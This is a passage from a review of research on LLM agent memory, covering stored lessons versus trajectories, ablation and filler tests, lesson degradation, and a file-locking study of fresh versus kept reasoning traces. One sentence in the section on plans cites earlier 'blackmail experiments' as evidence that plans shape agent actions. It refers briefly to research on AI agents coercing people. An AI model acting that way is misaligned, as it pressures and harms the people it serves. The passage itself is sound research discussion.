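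The study also used written reflection. In the GPT-4o version, the model wrote notes about each participant from the viewpoints of a psychologist, a behavioral economist, a political scientist and a demographer. For each question, the program added one expert's notes to the transcript. Park and colleagues left these notes out of the Opus 5.5 version because they "did not impact performance".

In Smallville, removing reflections did lower the ratings. This may be because a Smallville agent's memories didn't fit in its prompt, so a reflection could bring in facts that retrieval had missed. In the interview study, the whole interview was in the prompt, and the notes could only restate it or draw conclusions that a stronger model could reach without them. The two studies also measured different things, believability and predictive accuracy, and an answer can seem more personal and believable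 without being a more accurate prediction.

Longer reasoning didn't improve accuracy either, although more information about the person did. In a test with 64 participants, Opus 5.5 predicted 72.4% of survey answers correctly at medium effort, writing 134 tokens per call. At maximum effort, it wrote about twelve times as much, with the same accuracy. With a prompt that required four written reasoning steps, its accuracy was 72.3%.

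### Removing memory from agents that act

Other researchers have changed the memories of agents that carry out tasks and measured how often the agents succeed. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes an agent that stores several possible conclusions about its surroundings, each with a probability. It might record that a pan is probably in the cabinet but could be in a drawer. This agent solved 59.88% of its ALFWorld games, compared with 28.71% when it kept only the most likely conclusion about each thing and 22.58% when it could not add new memories from its observations.

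An agent that stored only its best guesses therefore did just six points better than one that learned nothing new. The paper attributes this to the reduced agent acting on overconfident memories that were often wrong. This experiment is more informative than deleting the memory, because the agent still had a functioning memory module and only the stored information changed. Part of the loss may have another cause, though, if the rest of the agent needed a list of alternatives to work properly.

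*BrainMem* (2026) reports a smaller effect for agents that plan tasks in simulated physical environments. Without memory, they completed 64.0% of tasks. Adding a working memory, a record of past events and a store of general knowledge, one after another, raised this to 76.0%. As in Smallville, the gain from each part may depend on which parts the agent already had.

The form in which an agent gets its memories may matter too. Du reports that on MemoryArena, a benchmark whose tasks build on one another over several sessions, agents with an active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with about 45% for agents with only a long prompt. If the prompt contained the same facts, the memory module helped mainly by finding the right ones. But the figures are second-hand, and they appear in the same passage as the mistaken account of Smallville.

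### Do agents act on their plans?

Most of the evidence about plans comes from tasks shorter than a day in Smallville. The earlier ALFWorld and blackmail experiments suggest that a plan's content can affect actions, but ALFWorld's household chores have only a few steps and no interruptions.

A day plan is harder to test because it leaves traces elsewhere in the agent's memory. If Klaus follows his plan and spends the morning at the library, his observations will mention the library and his research paper. If an experimenter deletes the plan at noon, those entries remain, and they may be enough for the model to continue the day as planned.

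*Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) describes agents with an architecture adapted from Generative Agents. They keep the current day plan in a working memory, separate from their record of past events, and update it when an activity ends or something interrupts them. An experimenter could therefore delete an agent's plan in the morning, or swap it for another agent's, without changing any other memory. The agent's movements over the rest of the day would then show how closely it follows the plan.

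## Lessons stored from earlier tasks: which ones agents use

A Reflexion agent uses its self-criticism only in further attempts at the same task. Other agents carry text over to new tasks. This text can be whole trajectories from earlier attempts or lessons, which are short rules that a model distills from those trajectories. A lesson takes up less of the prompt than a whole trajectory and may apply to more situations, but the model can draw the wrong lesson from an attempt.

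### ExpeL and ReasoningBank

ExpeL (2024) first has an agent attempt a set of training tasks, with up to three retries after a failure. A language model extends and edits a list of rules as it reads the resulting trajectories. On a new task, the program puts the rules into the prompt along with the most similar successful trajectories (two in ALFWorld and up to six for HotpotQA). One rule for HotpotQA is to look up a person's exact name when the search results are ambiguous.

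ReasoningBank (2025) keeps adding lessons while the agent is in use. After each task, a model judges whether the attempt succeeded and writes lessons from it, each with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice. For the next task, the program retrieves the three stored lessons that match it best. The prompt includes these lessons but no earlier trajectories.

*From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), describes the move from storing trajectories to storing lessons as the field's main line of development. One reason for the move is that agents tend to follow a successful trajectory closely, even when a small difference in the new situation calls for another action. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) calls this experience-following behavior, and the survey cites that paper as evidence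 that errors can spread through a memory that grows without limit. A general rule should be harder to copy blindly, but it helps only if the agent acts on it.

### Altering trajectories and lessons

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested this by altering the stored text before the agent read it. They used 13 models, nine benchmarks and four systems. The systems were ExpeL, ReasoningBank, Dynamic Cheatsheet (which keeps reusable hints and similar past solutions) and G-Memory (which several cooperating agents share). They call an agent faithful to its experience if altering the text significantly changes its behavior. This is the causal use discussed in earlier sections.

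| Alteration | Trajectories | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Keep the heading, delete the text | Keep the heading, delete the text |
| Shuffle | Put the steps in random order | – |
| Corrupt | – | Damage some of the words |
| Irrelevant | Substitute trajectories from unrelated tasks | Substitute statements unrelated to the task |
| Filler | – | Replace the text with symbols |

Altering trajectories often made agents much less successful. In ALFWorld, G-Memory with a large Qwen3 model solved 78.4% of 134 games. This fell to 47.8% when the researchers replaced its reference trajectories, which people had selected in advance, with irrelevant ones. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps of trajectories the agents had collected themselves lowered success from 75.4% to 47.0%. Emptying the Qwen3 agents' own trajectories lowered success by only 6.8 points, or nine games, which could be due to chance.

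Altering the lessons made little difference. The Qwen3 version of G-Memory solved 77.6% of the games when filler replaced its lessons, one game fewer than with the original lessons. ExpeL with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53 on HotpotQA with intact lessons and between 47 and 56 with altered ones.

The results for ReasoningBank are more surprising because its agent has only lessons to draw on. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, removing the lessons section lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success on all four kinds of site. Yet replacing the lessons with corrupted ones, irrelevant ones or filler did almost no harm, and sometimes slightly improved success. The lessons therefore had a positive total effect but a content effect close to zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent benefits from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text. The heading, which presents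 the text as experience from similar tasks, could also change how the agent works. But each site has only 106 to 187 tasks, so two runs could differ by around ten points by chance.

### Unequal tests

The altered trajectories were more misleading than the altered lessons, as the paper's HotpotQA example illustrates. In the irrelevant trajectory, the question is where Clara Novello's father was born, but the agent searches for two mathematicians and answers "yes". An agent that imitated this would search for the wrong people and give an absurd answer. The shuffled trajectory is also misleading because it puts the final answer before the searches.

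The irrelevant lessons, by contrast, are harmless remarks such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion." They don't recommend any action, so an agent that reads them carefully has no reason to behave differently. In the corrupted lessons, error codes replace a few words, but the advice to look up exact names is still easy to understand. An agent could rely heavily on that advice and perform just as well as it did with the original lessons.

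Trajectories also show the agent what valid commands look like. The critics of ReAct found that an agent could fail because the examples in its prompt lacked a command it needed. Irrelevant trajectories in ALFWorld may hurt performance because they lack needed commands too, regardless of how the agent uses the rest of their content.

In existing results, agents often do equally well without the content of their lessons, but these results don't show whether a wrong lesson would mislead them. A fairer comparison would replace each lesson with a plausible one that recommends the wrong action.

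### Three proposed causes

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak effect of lessons to the lessons themselves, the model and the task.

ReasoningBank's agent completed some WebArena tasks without stored lessons but failed them with lessons. In these failures, a lesson distracted the agent from the user's request, described a page that worked differently from the current one, or led the agent to stop checking too early. On shopping tasks, distraction accounted for 79.2% of these failures with Qwen3-32B and 45.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

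In one example, a user asks what refund to expect for an order canceled in 2022. The agent recalls a lesson that it doesn't need to open an order if the total is visible, so it reports the total from the list. Without lessons, it opens an order and reports $365.42, which counts as a success. But another example in the paper dates that order to May 2023, so the $365.42 answer must be wrong. The lesson apparently changed what the agent did, but the example doesn't show that it made the result worse.

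These failures are evidence against the claim that agents disregard lessons, because a lesson can only distract an agent that uses it. More likely, lessons help in some tasks and harm in others, so their effects partly cancel out in the average.

For the explanation based on the model, Zhao and colleagues used gradients, which estimate how much the model's output would change if a given part of the prompt changed slightly. The lessons scored low throughout the network. Trajectories scored higher, and the record of the current attempt dominated in the later layers. But the researchers took these measurements just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had shaped the agent's plan at the start, it would already have affected the current record, and its influence would be counted as the record's.

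The task-based explanation is that models can answer many questions from their training. On two sets of questions that require several facts, ExpeL with Qwen3-32B scored 62 and 48 out of 100. After any of the seven alterations to trajectories or lessons, it scored 63 to 65 on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second. Trajectories mattered as little as lessons, so these tasks are weak evidence of which kind of text agents use when they need help.

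### When rewriting makes lessons worse

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that bad lessons can harm an agent's performance, which would not happen if the agent ignored them. When they deleted a single stored procedure from an agent's memory in WebShop, the agent's success rate rose. The procedure had encouraged the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying a product. Because only one entry changed, this is better evidence that a lesson affected the agent's actions than a comparison of whole memory systems would be.

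Zhang and colleagues also compared lessons with the trajectories that models had distilled them from. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld tasks solved. The last column covers four versions of three lesson-writing systems: ACE, Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) and Dynamic Cheatsheet.

| Model | No memory | All trajectories | Lessons, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54 | 90 | 58–85 |
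| GPT-5 mini | 52 | 81 | 48–60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73–83 |

Trajectories had a clear advantage here, which agrees with the results of Zhao's team. The advantage was less consistent on AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks by writing code for simulated apps. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% on AppWorld without memory, 66% with all trajectories and 74% with lessons from ACE.

Lessons often got worse as the model updated them. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles, restricting what it could do or see at each update, and measured its accuracy after 400 steps.

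| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Only adds lessons, and can see the old ones | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but cannot edit them | 64.0 |
| Only adds lessons, and cannot see the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keeps the trajectories and writes no lessons | 76.6 |

Forbidding the model to rewrite old lessons, with no other change, raised accuracy by 6.8 points, about a fifth of the gap to raw trajectories. Hiding the old lessons added another 20 points. The paper describes rewriting as the most damaging step and claims that forbidding it recovers most of the gap, but much of the damage seems to come from the model building on its earlier mistakes, even when it leaves the old text alone.

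Stored lessons can wrongly merge tasks that only look alike. In ALFWorld, placing an object and cleaning it before placing it need different steps, and a lesson that covers both can leave out the condition that distinguishes them. Lessons can also fit a narrow set of examples too closely. After repeated updates on one family of puzzles, GPT-5.4 still solved the puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations.

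Newer models can also get worse at a task as they manage their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78% on the puzzles without memory, rose to 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its starting score. Because scores fluctuate, measuring from the highest point exaggerates the decline.

### Gain, regression and running again

In one of the paper's tests, GPT-5.4 started with 19 puzzles that it had solved without memory. It updated its stored lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solution available every time. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles.

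Some of that loss would probably have happened without any memory. The researchers chose puzzles the model had solved, and a model that solves a puzzle once may fail on the next try. In ten runs on a broader set of 33 solvable puzzles, accuracy averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. Repeated updating still lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but that is less than half the loss in the headline result.

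Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, build this correction into their measurements. They run each task three times without memory and let B be the majority outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. If M is the outcome of a run with memory, then

Gain = P(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = P(M = 0 | B = 1)

Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent now solves, and regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it now fails. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task on any run, it has about a 90% chance of solving it in at least two of its three runs, which counts as solving the task. A further run will still fail one time in five, even if nothing has changed.

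Lee and colleagues therefore ran the agent another three times without memory and calculated the same two rates. In this *rerun baseline*, regression was 9.7%, meaning the agent failed that share of the tasks it had solved before. If regression is also 9.7% with a memory system, the memory has done no measurable harm on those tasks, and a lower figure means it has made the agent more reliable.

### Lessons with links to their evidence

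The same paper introduces WikiTrace, a memory system in which a model reads each training trajectory and writes up to three lessons and a summary of why the attempt succeeded or failed. Each lesson links to the summary and the full trajectory, and includes the conditions under which it applies. The agent starts a new task with all the lessons in its prompt. It is instructed to open the linked files when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another, comes from a failed attempt or has led to an action that didn't work.

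The table compares WikiTrace with AWM, ReasoningBank, ExpeL and Insights Only, a version in which the agent had the same lessons but no access to the files. All agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures are averages over eight test sets from five benchmarks.

| Memory | Score | Regression (%) | Gain above a rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7 | 0 |
| ExpeL, AWM and ReasoningBank | 80.3 to 81.7 | similar to a rerun or higher | 7 to 14 |
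| Insights Only | 87.0 | 6.5 | 27 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 4.5 | 35 |

Lessons without links raised the average score by 7.5 points. No condition tested filler text in place of the lessons, so the comparison doesn't prove that their content caused the gain, but the pattern across benchmarks makes it likely. In PlanCraft, where the agent crafts Minecraft items under specific rules, the score for items absent from training rose from 56.3 to 73.0. On a set of customer-service tasks, the score fell from 86.8 to 85.1. The benefit was largest where the agent had unfamiliar rules to learn, and there would be less reason to expect that if any added text helped.

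The links added 3.2 points. Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the source files, but WikiTrace agents also had instructions to question their lessons. In the text-based benchmarks, even runs where the agent opened no files scored 0.6 to 12.4 points higher than the matching Insights Only runs. The instructions may have made the agent more selective, or these runs may have been going well anyway.

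Opening the files seems to have helped most when the agent had run into trouble. WikiTrace beat Insights Only by 10.4 points when the agent opened a file because something had gone wrong, and by 3.7 points otherwise. In one PlanCraft task, a lesson from a failed attempt ruled out a crafting procedure that another lesson recommended. The WikiTrace agent checked the successful attempt, saw that the procedure worked and completed the task. The Insights Only agent followed the wrong lesson and failed.

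### Failures that begin with a lesson

Lee and colleagues also collected all 355 cases, across the five memory systems, in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three runs without memory. They used a language model to compare each failed run with a successful one, find where the two diverged and look for a connection to something in memory. The model attributed 52% of the failures to a memory item the agent had followed.

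| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The item was wrong | 70 |
| The item was correct but didn't apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misread or misused a suitable item | 45 |
| The agent followed a sound item but overlooked a better one | 28 |
| No connection to memory found | 171 |

In one of these failures, the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp. ALFWorld requires the agent to hold the vase while the lamp is on, but one of ExpeL's rules allowed the object to lie beside the lamp instead. The agent switched on the lamp next to the vase and declared the task done. The rule was contradicted by one of the trajectories behind it, in which the lamp was already on with a pencil beside it and the game ended only when the agent picked up the pencil.

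A lesson that is correct for some tasks can do similar damage in others. In AppWorld, a user asked the agent to do what his friend Ronald had requested in a text message. A ReasoningBank lesson recommended replying to such requests by text, which was right when someone had asked for information, but Ronald wanted a purchase and a payment request. The agent also sent him a confirmation, and failed because the task didn't call for a message.

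The 52% figure is uncertain because the judge had to rely mostly on the agent's written reasoning, which may not be faithful. A stronger test would be to delete the lesson and run the same task several more times, as Zhang's team did with the WebShop procedure.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Zhao's team concluded that agents often disregard lessons, while Lee and colleagues found agents that failed because they followed them. The findings differ largely because the studies measured different things. The judge linked 184 of the 355 failures to memory, out of about 12,300 test runs. That is 1.5% of all runs, which would barely change an average score even if the judge was right every time.

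Gains and losses can also cancel out. On PlanCraft, the agent with ExpeL solved an average of 16 tasks per trial that it had usually failed without memory, and failed 16 that it had usually solved. Some of these results would have changed on a rerun anyway. Zhao and colleagues mainly compared average success rates, so they could have missed lessons that strongly affected individual tasks.

The lessons also differed in how much new information they gave the agent. A competent model will probably refine a failed search without being told to, so deleting a rule about it changes little. But the model can't guess whether an ALFWorld task requires the agent to be holding the vase, so a lesson about that can help or hurt, depending on whether it is correct. WikiTrace's lessons were specific in this way, and each included the conditions for using it.

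Another difference is that Lee and colleagues ran ExpeL without the similar trajectories it normally retrieves. Its agent had only the rules to go on, so it may have followed them more closely than the ExpeL agents in the other study did. This can't explain the whole disagreement, since ReasoningBank had no trajectories in either study.

The effect of model choice is less clear. Zhao and colleagues tested ExpeL with Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them reacted weakly to changes in their lessons. The larger models should have written better lessons, so the researchers conclude that poor lessons are only part of the problem. But larger models also need less advice, which could offset any improvement in its quality.

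### Letting the agent decide when to look

If a lesson is useful only in some situations, an agent might do better to consult its memory only when it needs help. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents*. In their method, ExpWeaver, they leave the stored text unchanged and tell the agent that it may consult past experience while it reasons. If the agent writes a special marker, the program retrieves the relevant entries and adds them before the next action.

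Models differed greatly in how often they chose to consult stored lessons. With ReasoningBank's lessons in ALFWorld, Qwen3-32B did so 2.17 times per game, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.82 times and GPT-5.2 almost never. Zhao and colleagues report that in nearly all settings, ExpWeaver beat both standard approaches, which show the lessons at the start or at every step. Because GPT-5.2 hardly read any of ReasoningBank's lessons, any such advantage it had there would have to come from leaving them out of the prompt or from the change in instructions, rather than from well-timed lessons.

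Training increased ExpWeaver's advantage for a small model. After reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B's success rate was 5.3 percentage points higher with ExpWeaver than with lessons given at the start, and 8.0 points higher than with lessons given at every step.

To test whether the lessons themselves helped, Zhao and colleagues let the agent ask for lessons in one condition but returned nothing. In another, they supplied lessons at random moments, about as often as the agent would have asked. The table shows the scores with ReasoningBank.

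| Model and benchmark | Lessons on request | Nothing returned | Lessons at random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, ALFWorld | 73.4 | 71.6 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, WebShop | 59.7 | 54.6 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HotpotQA | 45.3 | 43.0 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ALFWorld | 91.8 | 86.6 | 84.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, WebShop | 53.3 | 50.9 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, HotpotQA | 55.0 | 53.0 | 52.0 |

The scores are fairly noisy. With G-Memory on WebShop, for example, Qwen3-32B queried memory for experience only 0.04 times per task, so returning nothing could have affected at most about 4% of the tasks. Its score still fell by 6 points, and most of the differences in the table are no larger than 6 points.

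Their direction is more consistent. The agent scored best in every row when it received lessons on request, and in five of the six rows it did worse with lessons at random moments than with no lessons. An agent that ignored the content of its lessons should have done about equally well in all three conditions.

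## A file-locking task: fresh reasoning compared with kept reasoning

Stored lessons come from earlier tasks, but an agent's reasoning traces from the current task can also stay in the prompt for later steps. In an October 2026 study, Mouseli and Moayedi compared writing a trace just before an action with keeping it as a memory for later actions.

### The task

The agent works in a small file system with three log files (alpha.log, beta.log and gamma.log) and report.txt. Each file is in one of two folders, /logs or /archive, and is either locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log file to /archive, never touch a locked file, and leave report.txt locked. It gives one command per turn and has eight turns.

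The first message shows which files are locked. After the second, fourth and sixth commands of each episode, a background job picks a file at random and toggles its lock. The next message names the file but not its new state. The agent can use a turn to check the file, or it can count the toggles since it last knew the lock's state. If the count is odd, the state has changed. All earlier messages and commands stay in the prompt, so the agent never needs its old reasoning to recover a fact.

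The paper includes a complete episode by an agent that doesn't reason. At the start, alpha.log is unlocked and the other three files are locked. The agent goes to /logs and finds only beta.log and gamma.log, because alpha.log is already in the archive. The agent is then told that the job has toggled gamma.log. That file was locked, so it must now be unlocked, but the agent uses a turn to check before moving it. The next toggle unlocks beta.log, and the agent again checks the file and moves it. The last toggle locks beta.log, which no longer matters because the file is in the archive. The agent checks it once more and ends the episode, having completed the task by looking up each lock instead of inferring it.

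### Writing reasoning and keeping it

Mouseli and Moayedi tested Qwen3-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B, which can both act with or without a trace. When they reason, they write a trace and then a visible reply that ends with the command, often after a short explanation. The program can keep the commands alone, the whole replies (the default for these models), or both the replies and the traces.

A violation is an attempt to move or delete a locked file that is still in /logs. The violation rate V is the number of violations divided by all attempts to move or delete a file in /logs. The two effects are

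effect of writing = V(no reasoning, commands kept) − V(reasoning, commands kept)

effect of keeping = V(reasoning, commands kept) − V(reasoning, everything kept)

The table gives violation rates and the share of episodes in which the agent completed the task without touching a locked file, in percent.

| Agent | Qwen3-8B, violations | Qwen3-8B, success | Qwen3.5-9B, violations | Qwen3.5-9B, success |
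|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, commands kept | 22.8 | 44 | 15.2 | 35 |
| Reasoning, commands kept | 1.9 | 76 | 4.8 | 53 |
| Reasoning, replies kept | 2.3 | 74 | 3.7 | 53 |
| Reasoning, everything kept | 1.4 | 76 | 3.4 | 65 |

For Qwen3-8B, writing reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points, and keeping it lowered the rate by another 0.5, which could be chance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the reductions were 10.4 and about 1.4 points. The Qwen3.5-9B results are less precise and are compatible with a keeping effect up to 44% as large as the writing effect, compared with 7.6% for Qwen3-8B.

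Keeping the traces also raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 12.7 points, an improvement that the violation rate does not reflect. The gain came mainly from the agent leaving report.txt locked at the end more often.

Reasoning helped a surprising amount, given that an agent has to keep track of only three toggles. The argument that hard problems need many successive steps hardly applies here, and most failures had nothing to do with tracking changes. In 106 of the 112 cases where the non-reasoning Qwen3-8B agent tried to move or delete a locked log file, the last value in the record showed that the file was locked, and no toggle had followed. This agent also checked locks more often than the reasoning agents did, about three times per episode instead of one and a half. It had the information but didn't act on it, like the grid-world agent that walked into walls it could identify.

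### When kept reasoning helps

Keeping earlier reasoning has only a small effect on agents that also reason afresh. Mouseli and Moayedi tested what the kept text does for agents that don't reason afresh. They took 400 decisions per model from saved episodes and rebuilt each prompt with different parts of the earlier text. The table gives the number of violations.

| Earlier text kept | Qwen3-8B, no new reasoning | Qwen3-8B, new reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, no new reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, new reasoning |
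|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 21 | 2 | 39 | 4 |
| Replies | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Replies and traces | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

How many violations each use of reasoning removes depends on which we add first. For Qwen3-8B, adding new reasoning first removes 19 of the 21 violations, and then keeping the old text removes the other 2. In the opposite order, keeping the old text removes 16 and new reasoning removes the other 5. For Qwen3.5-9B, either one alone removes at least 34 of the 39. The two are largely substitutes in these decisions, so the paper's title, *Computation, Not Memory*, describes only what happens when the agent already reasons at every step.

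Kept reasoning is not a perfect substitute for fresh reasoning, however. Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 safe moves of log files when it had its old reasoning in the prompt but did no new reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh with only its old commands in the prompt. It avoided violations partly by doing less of its job. The old reasoning also came from episodes in which the agent had reasoned at every turn, so an agent that never reasoned would have had none to keep.

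Most of this benefit came from the short explanations in the replies, since adding the full traces changed little. Unlike many of the stored lessons discussed earlier, these explanations lost most of their value when filler replaced them. When the researchers replaced each explanation with the word "Noted." repeated to the same length, Qwen3-8B committed 21 violations instead of 6, and Qwen3.5-9B committed 26 instead of 4. With sentences that only stated a file's lock, the models committed 14 and 24 violations, respectively. With sentences that combined a lock with an action, such as a plan to move the file, they committed 9 and 8.

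Keeping full traces became useful in longer episodes. Over sixteen turns and seven toggles, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning, 4.6% with reasoning and only the commands kept, and 1.7% with everything kept. Keeping just the replies made no difference (4.8%). The 2.8-point gain from keeping everything is small next to the effect of reasoning at all, but it removed well over half of the remaining violations.

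Keeping old traces also made the model write less. In the eight-turn episodes, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of new reasoning per turn when the program deleted its old traces and about 3,600 when the program kept them. Violation rates were similar, so the agent did about as well with less than half as much new reasoning. The effect of keeping doesn't measure this benefit.

In other formats, deleting old reasoning can stop the model from writing new reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi also ran Qwen3-8B with a plain-text record in place of its usual chat format. When the record contained only commands, 87% of the model's turns had fewer than 20 characters of reasoning, compared with 13% when it also contained the earlier reasoning. *Think or Remember* (2026) reports a similar case in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science tasks. When the program left empty blocks in place of a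 model's earlier reasoning, the median length of its new reasoning fell from 380 tokens per call to one. In cases like these, comparing runs with and without the old reasoning mostly measures the value of writing new reasoning, rather than the value of keeping the old.

### Notes that go out of date

An agent's note that a file is unlocked goes out of date when the lock changes. Mouseli and Moayedi looked for points in saved episodes where the agent had correctly noted that a log file was unlocked and nothing had happened to the file since. They then compared the agent's next command with and without an announcement that the job had just toggled the file's lock, which would mean the file was now locked. In most cases, the researchers added the announcement themselves. The table shows in how many of the 75 cases Qwen3-8B tried to move the file.

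| Qwen3-8B agent | No toggle (moving is safe) | Toggle (moving breaks the rule) |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, no notes | 10 | 10 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 | 31 |
| Reasoning, no notes | 36 | 19 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 | 21 |

Without reasoning, the agent followed its note almost as often when the note was wrong as when it was right. The note raised the number of correct moves from 10 to 36 and the number of forbidden moves from 10 to 31. With reasoning, the agent responded much more to the announcement.

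The researchers measure this response as the change in the share of cases where the agent moves the file, counted as positive if the change fits the new lock. The response is (36 − 31)/75, or 0.07, for the second row of the table and 0.41 for the last row. They also tested 75 cases of the opposite kind, where a toggle unlocked a file noted as locked. Across both kinds of case, reasoning raised the response of Qwen3-8B with notes from 0.07 to 0.33, and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.11 to 0.31.

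Reasoning did not always reduce forbidden moves. The agent with neither reasoning nor notes made the fewest because it seldom moved the file. Outdated notes also did not mislead both models. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B moved the newly locked file in 17 cases with its notes and 20 without them. With reasoning and notes, it moved the file only once and often checked it first.

The Qwen3-8B agent with reasoning and notes moved a locked file in 21 cases. In all of them, the job had also toggled that file earlier in the episode, and the agent concluded in its trace that the file was unlocked. In eleven cases, it first wrote that the job had toggled the file "again". As in the poker games, the agent reached a wrong conclusion and then acted on it.

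The model may have confused the new toggle with the earlier one. To test this, the researchers labeled each announcement with the command it followed and told the agent that every announcement was a separate event. The labels gave no information about the locks, but in a new run of the same cases they cut forbidden moves from 26 to 13. The labels made no clear difference when the agent worked without reasoning. This suggests that the agent needs the trace to combine the events, and that a clearer record makes the trace more accurate.

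Agents handle an outdated note better when the prompt states the new value outright. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave Qwen3 models tasks such as booking a meeting room, where a stored note listed an old room and a separate entry for current information listed the right one. The 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter models never followed the plain outdated note. But when the researchers made the note look newer and more trustworthy, the 8-billion-parameter model followed it in 94% to 100% of cases at the two strongest settings. A larger model was not always safer, because it relied more on dates, which were misleading here. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 such conflicts, finds that a model can recognize a memory as outdated and still fail to apply the new information.

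### Testing the content of the trace

To test whether new reasoning helps because of its content, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and put different texts before the command. The table shows violations and attempts. These rates can't be compared with rates from complete episodes, because the researchers selected the prompts and always took the model's most probable command.

| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
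|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots, as many as the trace has tokens | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Trace from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own trace | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots rule out extra tokens alone as the source of the gain. For Qwen3-8B, the content effect is about 41 percentage points out of a total effect of 43, a much larger share than in the group-conversation experiment. Like other filler tests, though, this one doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the step-by-step computation that writing a trace makes possible.

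Traces from other episodes were fluent and about the same kind of task, but they did not help, so the benefit does not come from style or general advice. Qwen3-8B did worse per attempt with these traces than with none, presumably because they described the wrong locks.

The accurate table tests whether the agent only needs to know the current state. It did not work as well as a trace. Given the table, Qwen3-8B stopped checking files and started moving them, often including files the table listed as locked. It committed more violations in total than with no text, although a smaller share of its attempts broke the rule. Correct facts were not enough without reasoning about what to do with them. The model had to act on the table immediately, so the result doesn't show how well it would use the table if it could also reason.

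### Swapping and editing traces

The researchers tested whether the agent acts on its trace when the trace conflicts with the record. They made pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, had the model write a trace for each, and then swapped the traces. Because the same model wrote both traces in nearly identical situations, swapping them is less artificial than inserting a handwritten sentence.

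When each version of the task was paired with its own trace, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file and moved the unlocked one in 45 of 114 pairs. When the file was locked but the trace came from the unlocked version, it moved the file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 41 of 104 pairs, the same number as when the file was unlocked. With the trace held fixed, at most two pairs differed in whether the agent moved the file when the record changed. So the agent does not decide from the record and treat the trace as commentary, at least when it has to act immediately after the trace.

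In a second set of pairs, the job had toggled the file once, so the agent had to update the starting value. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to follow the outdated value, moving the file in 17 of 122 pairs when it was now locked and in 4 when it was now unlocked. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 pairs when locked and 37 when unlocked. Exchanging the traces reversed this pattern, to 39 when locked and 4 when unlocked.

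Qwen3.5-9B behaved differently: reasoning made it more cautious but not much better at telling the two situations apart. It moved the locked file in 98 of 303 pairs without reasoning and in 7 with it, but with reasoning it also moved the unlocked file in only 12. Exchanging its traces had little effect, which is unsurprising when both traces usually lead to the same decision.

A swap replaces everything in the trace, including the plan. The researchers also edited only the explicit statements about the file's lock, changing "locked" to "unlocked" or the reverse. As a control, they put the same words in capital letters, which had almost no effect. When the file was locked, changing the lock statements made the command to move it more probable, but by only 28% as much as a full swap for Qwen3-8B and 23% as much for Qwen3.5-9B. It changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair.

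The action therefore doesn't depend mainly on the stated lock. In one edited trace, alpha.log is listed as unlocked, but the conclusion still reads "alpha.log: unlocked (don't touch)", and the agent leaves the file alone. The agent seems to follow the trace's conclusion even when it no longer fits the facts above it. But the edits missed some statements, such as those that called the file "it", so the altered traces may also have contained contradictory facts. And because the edits came after the model had finished its plan, they can't show how much the stated lock influenced the plan.

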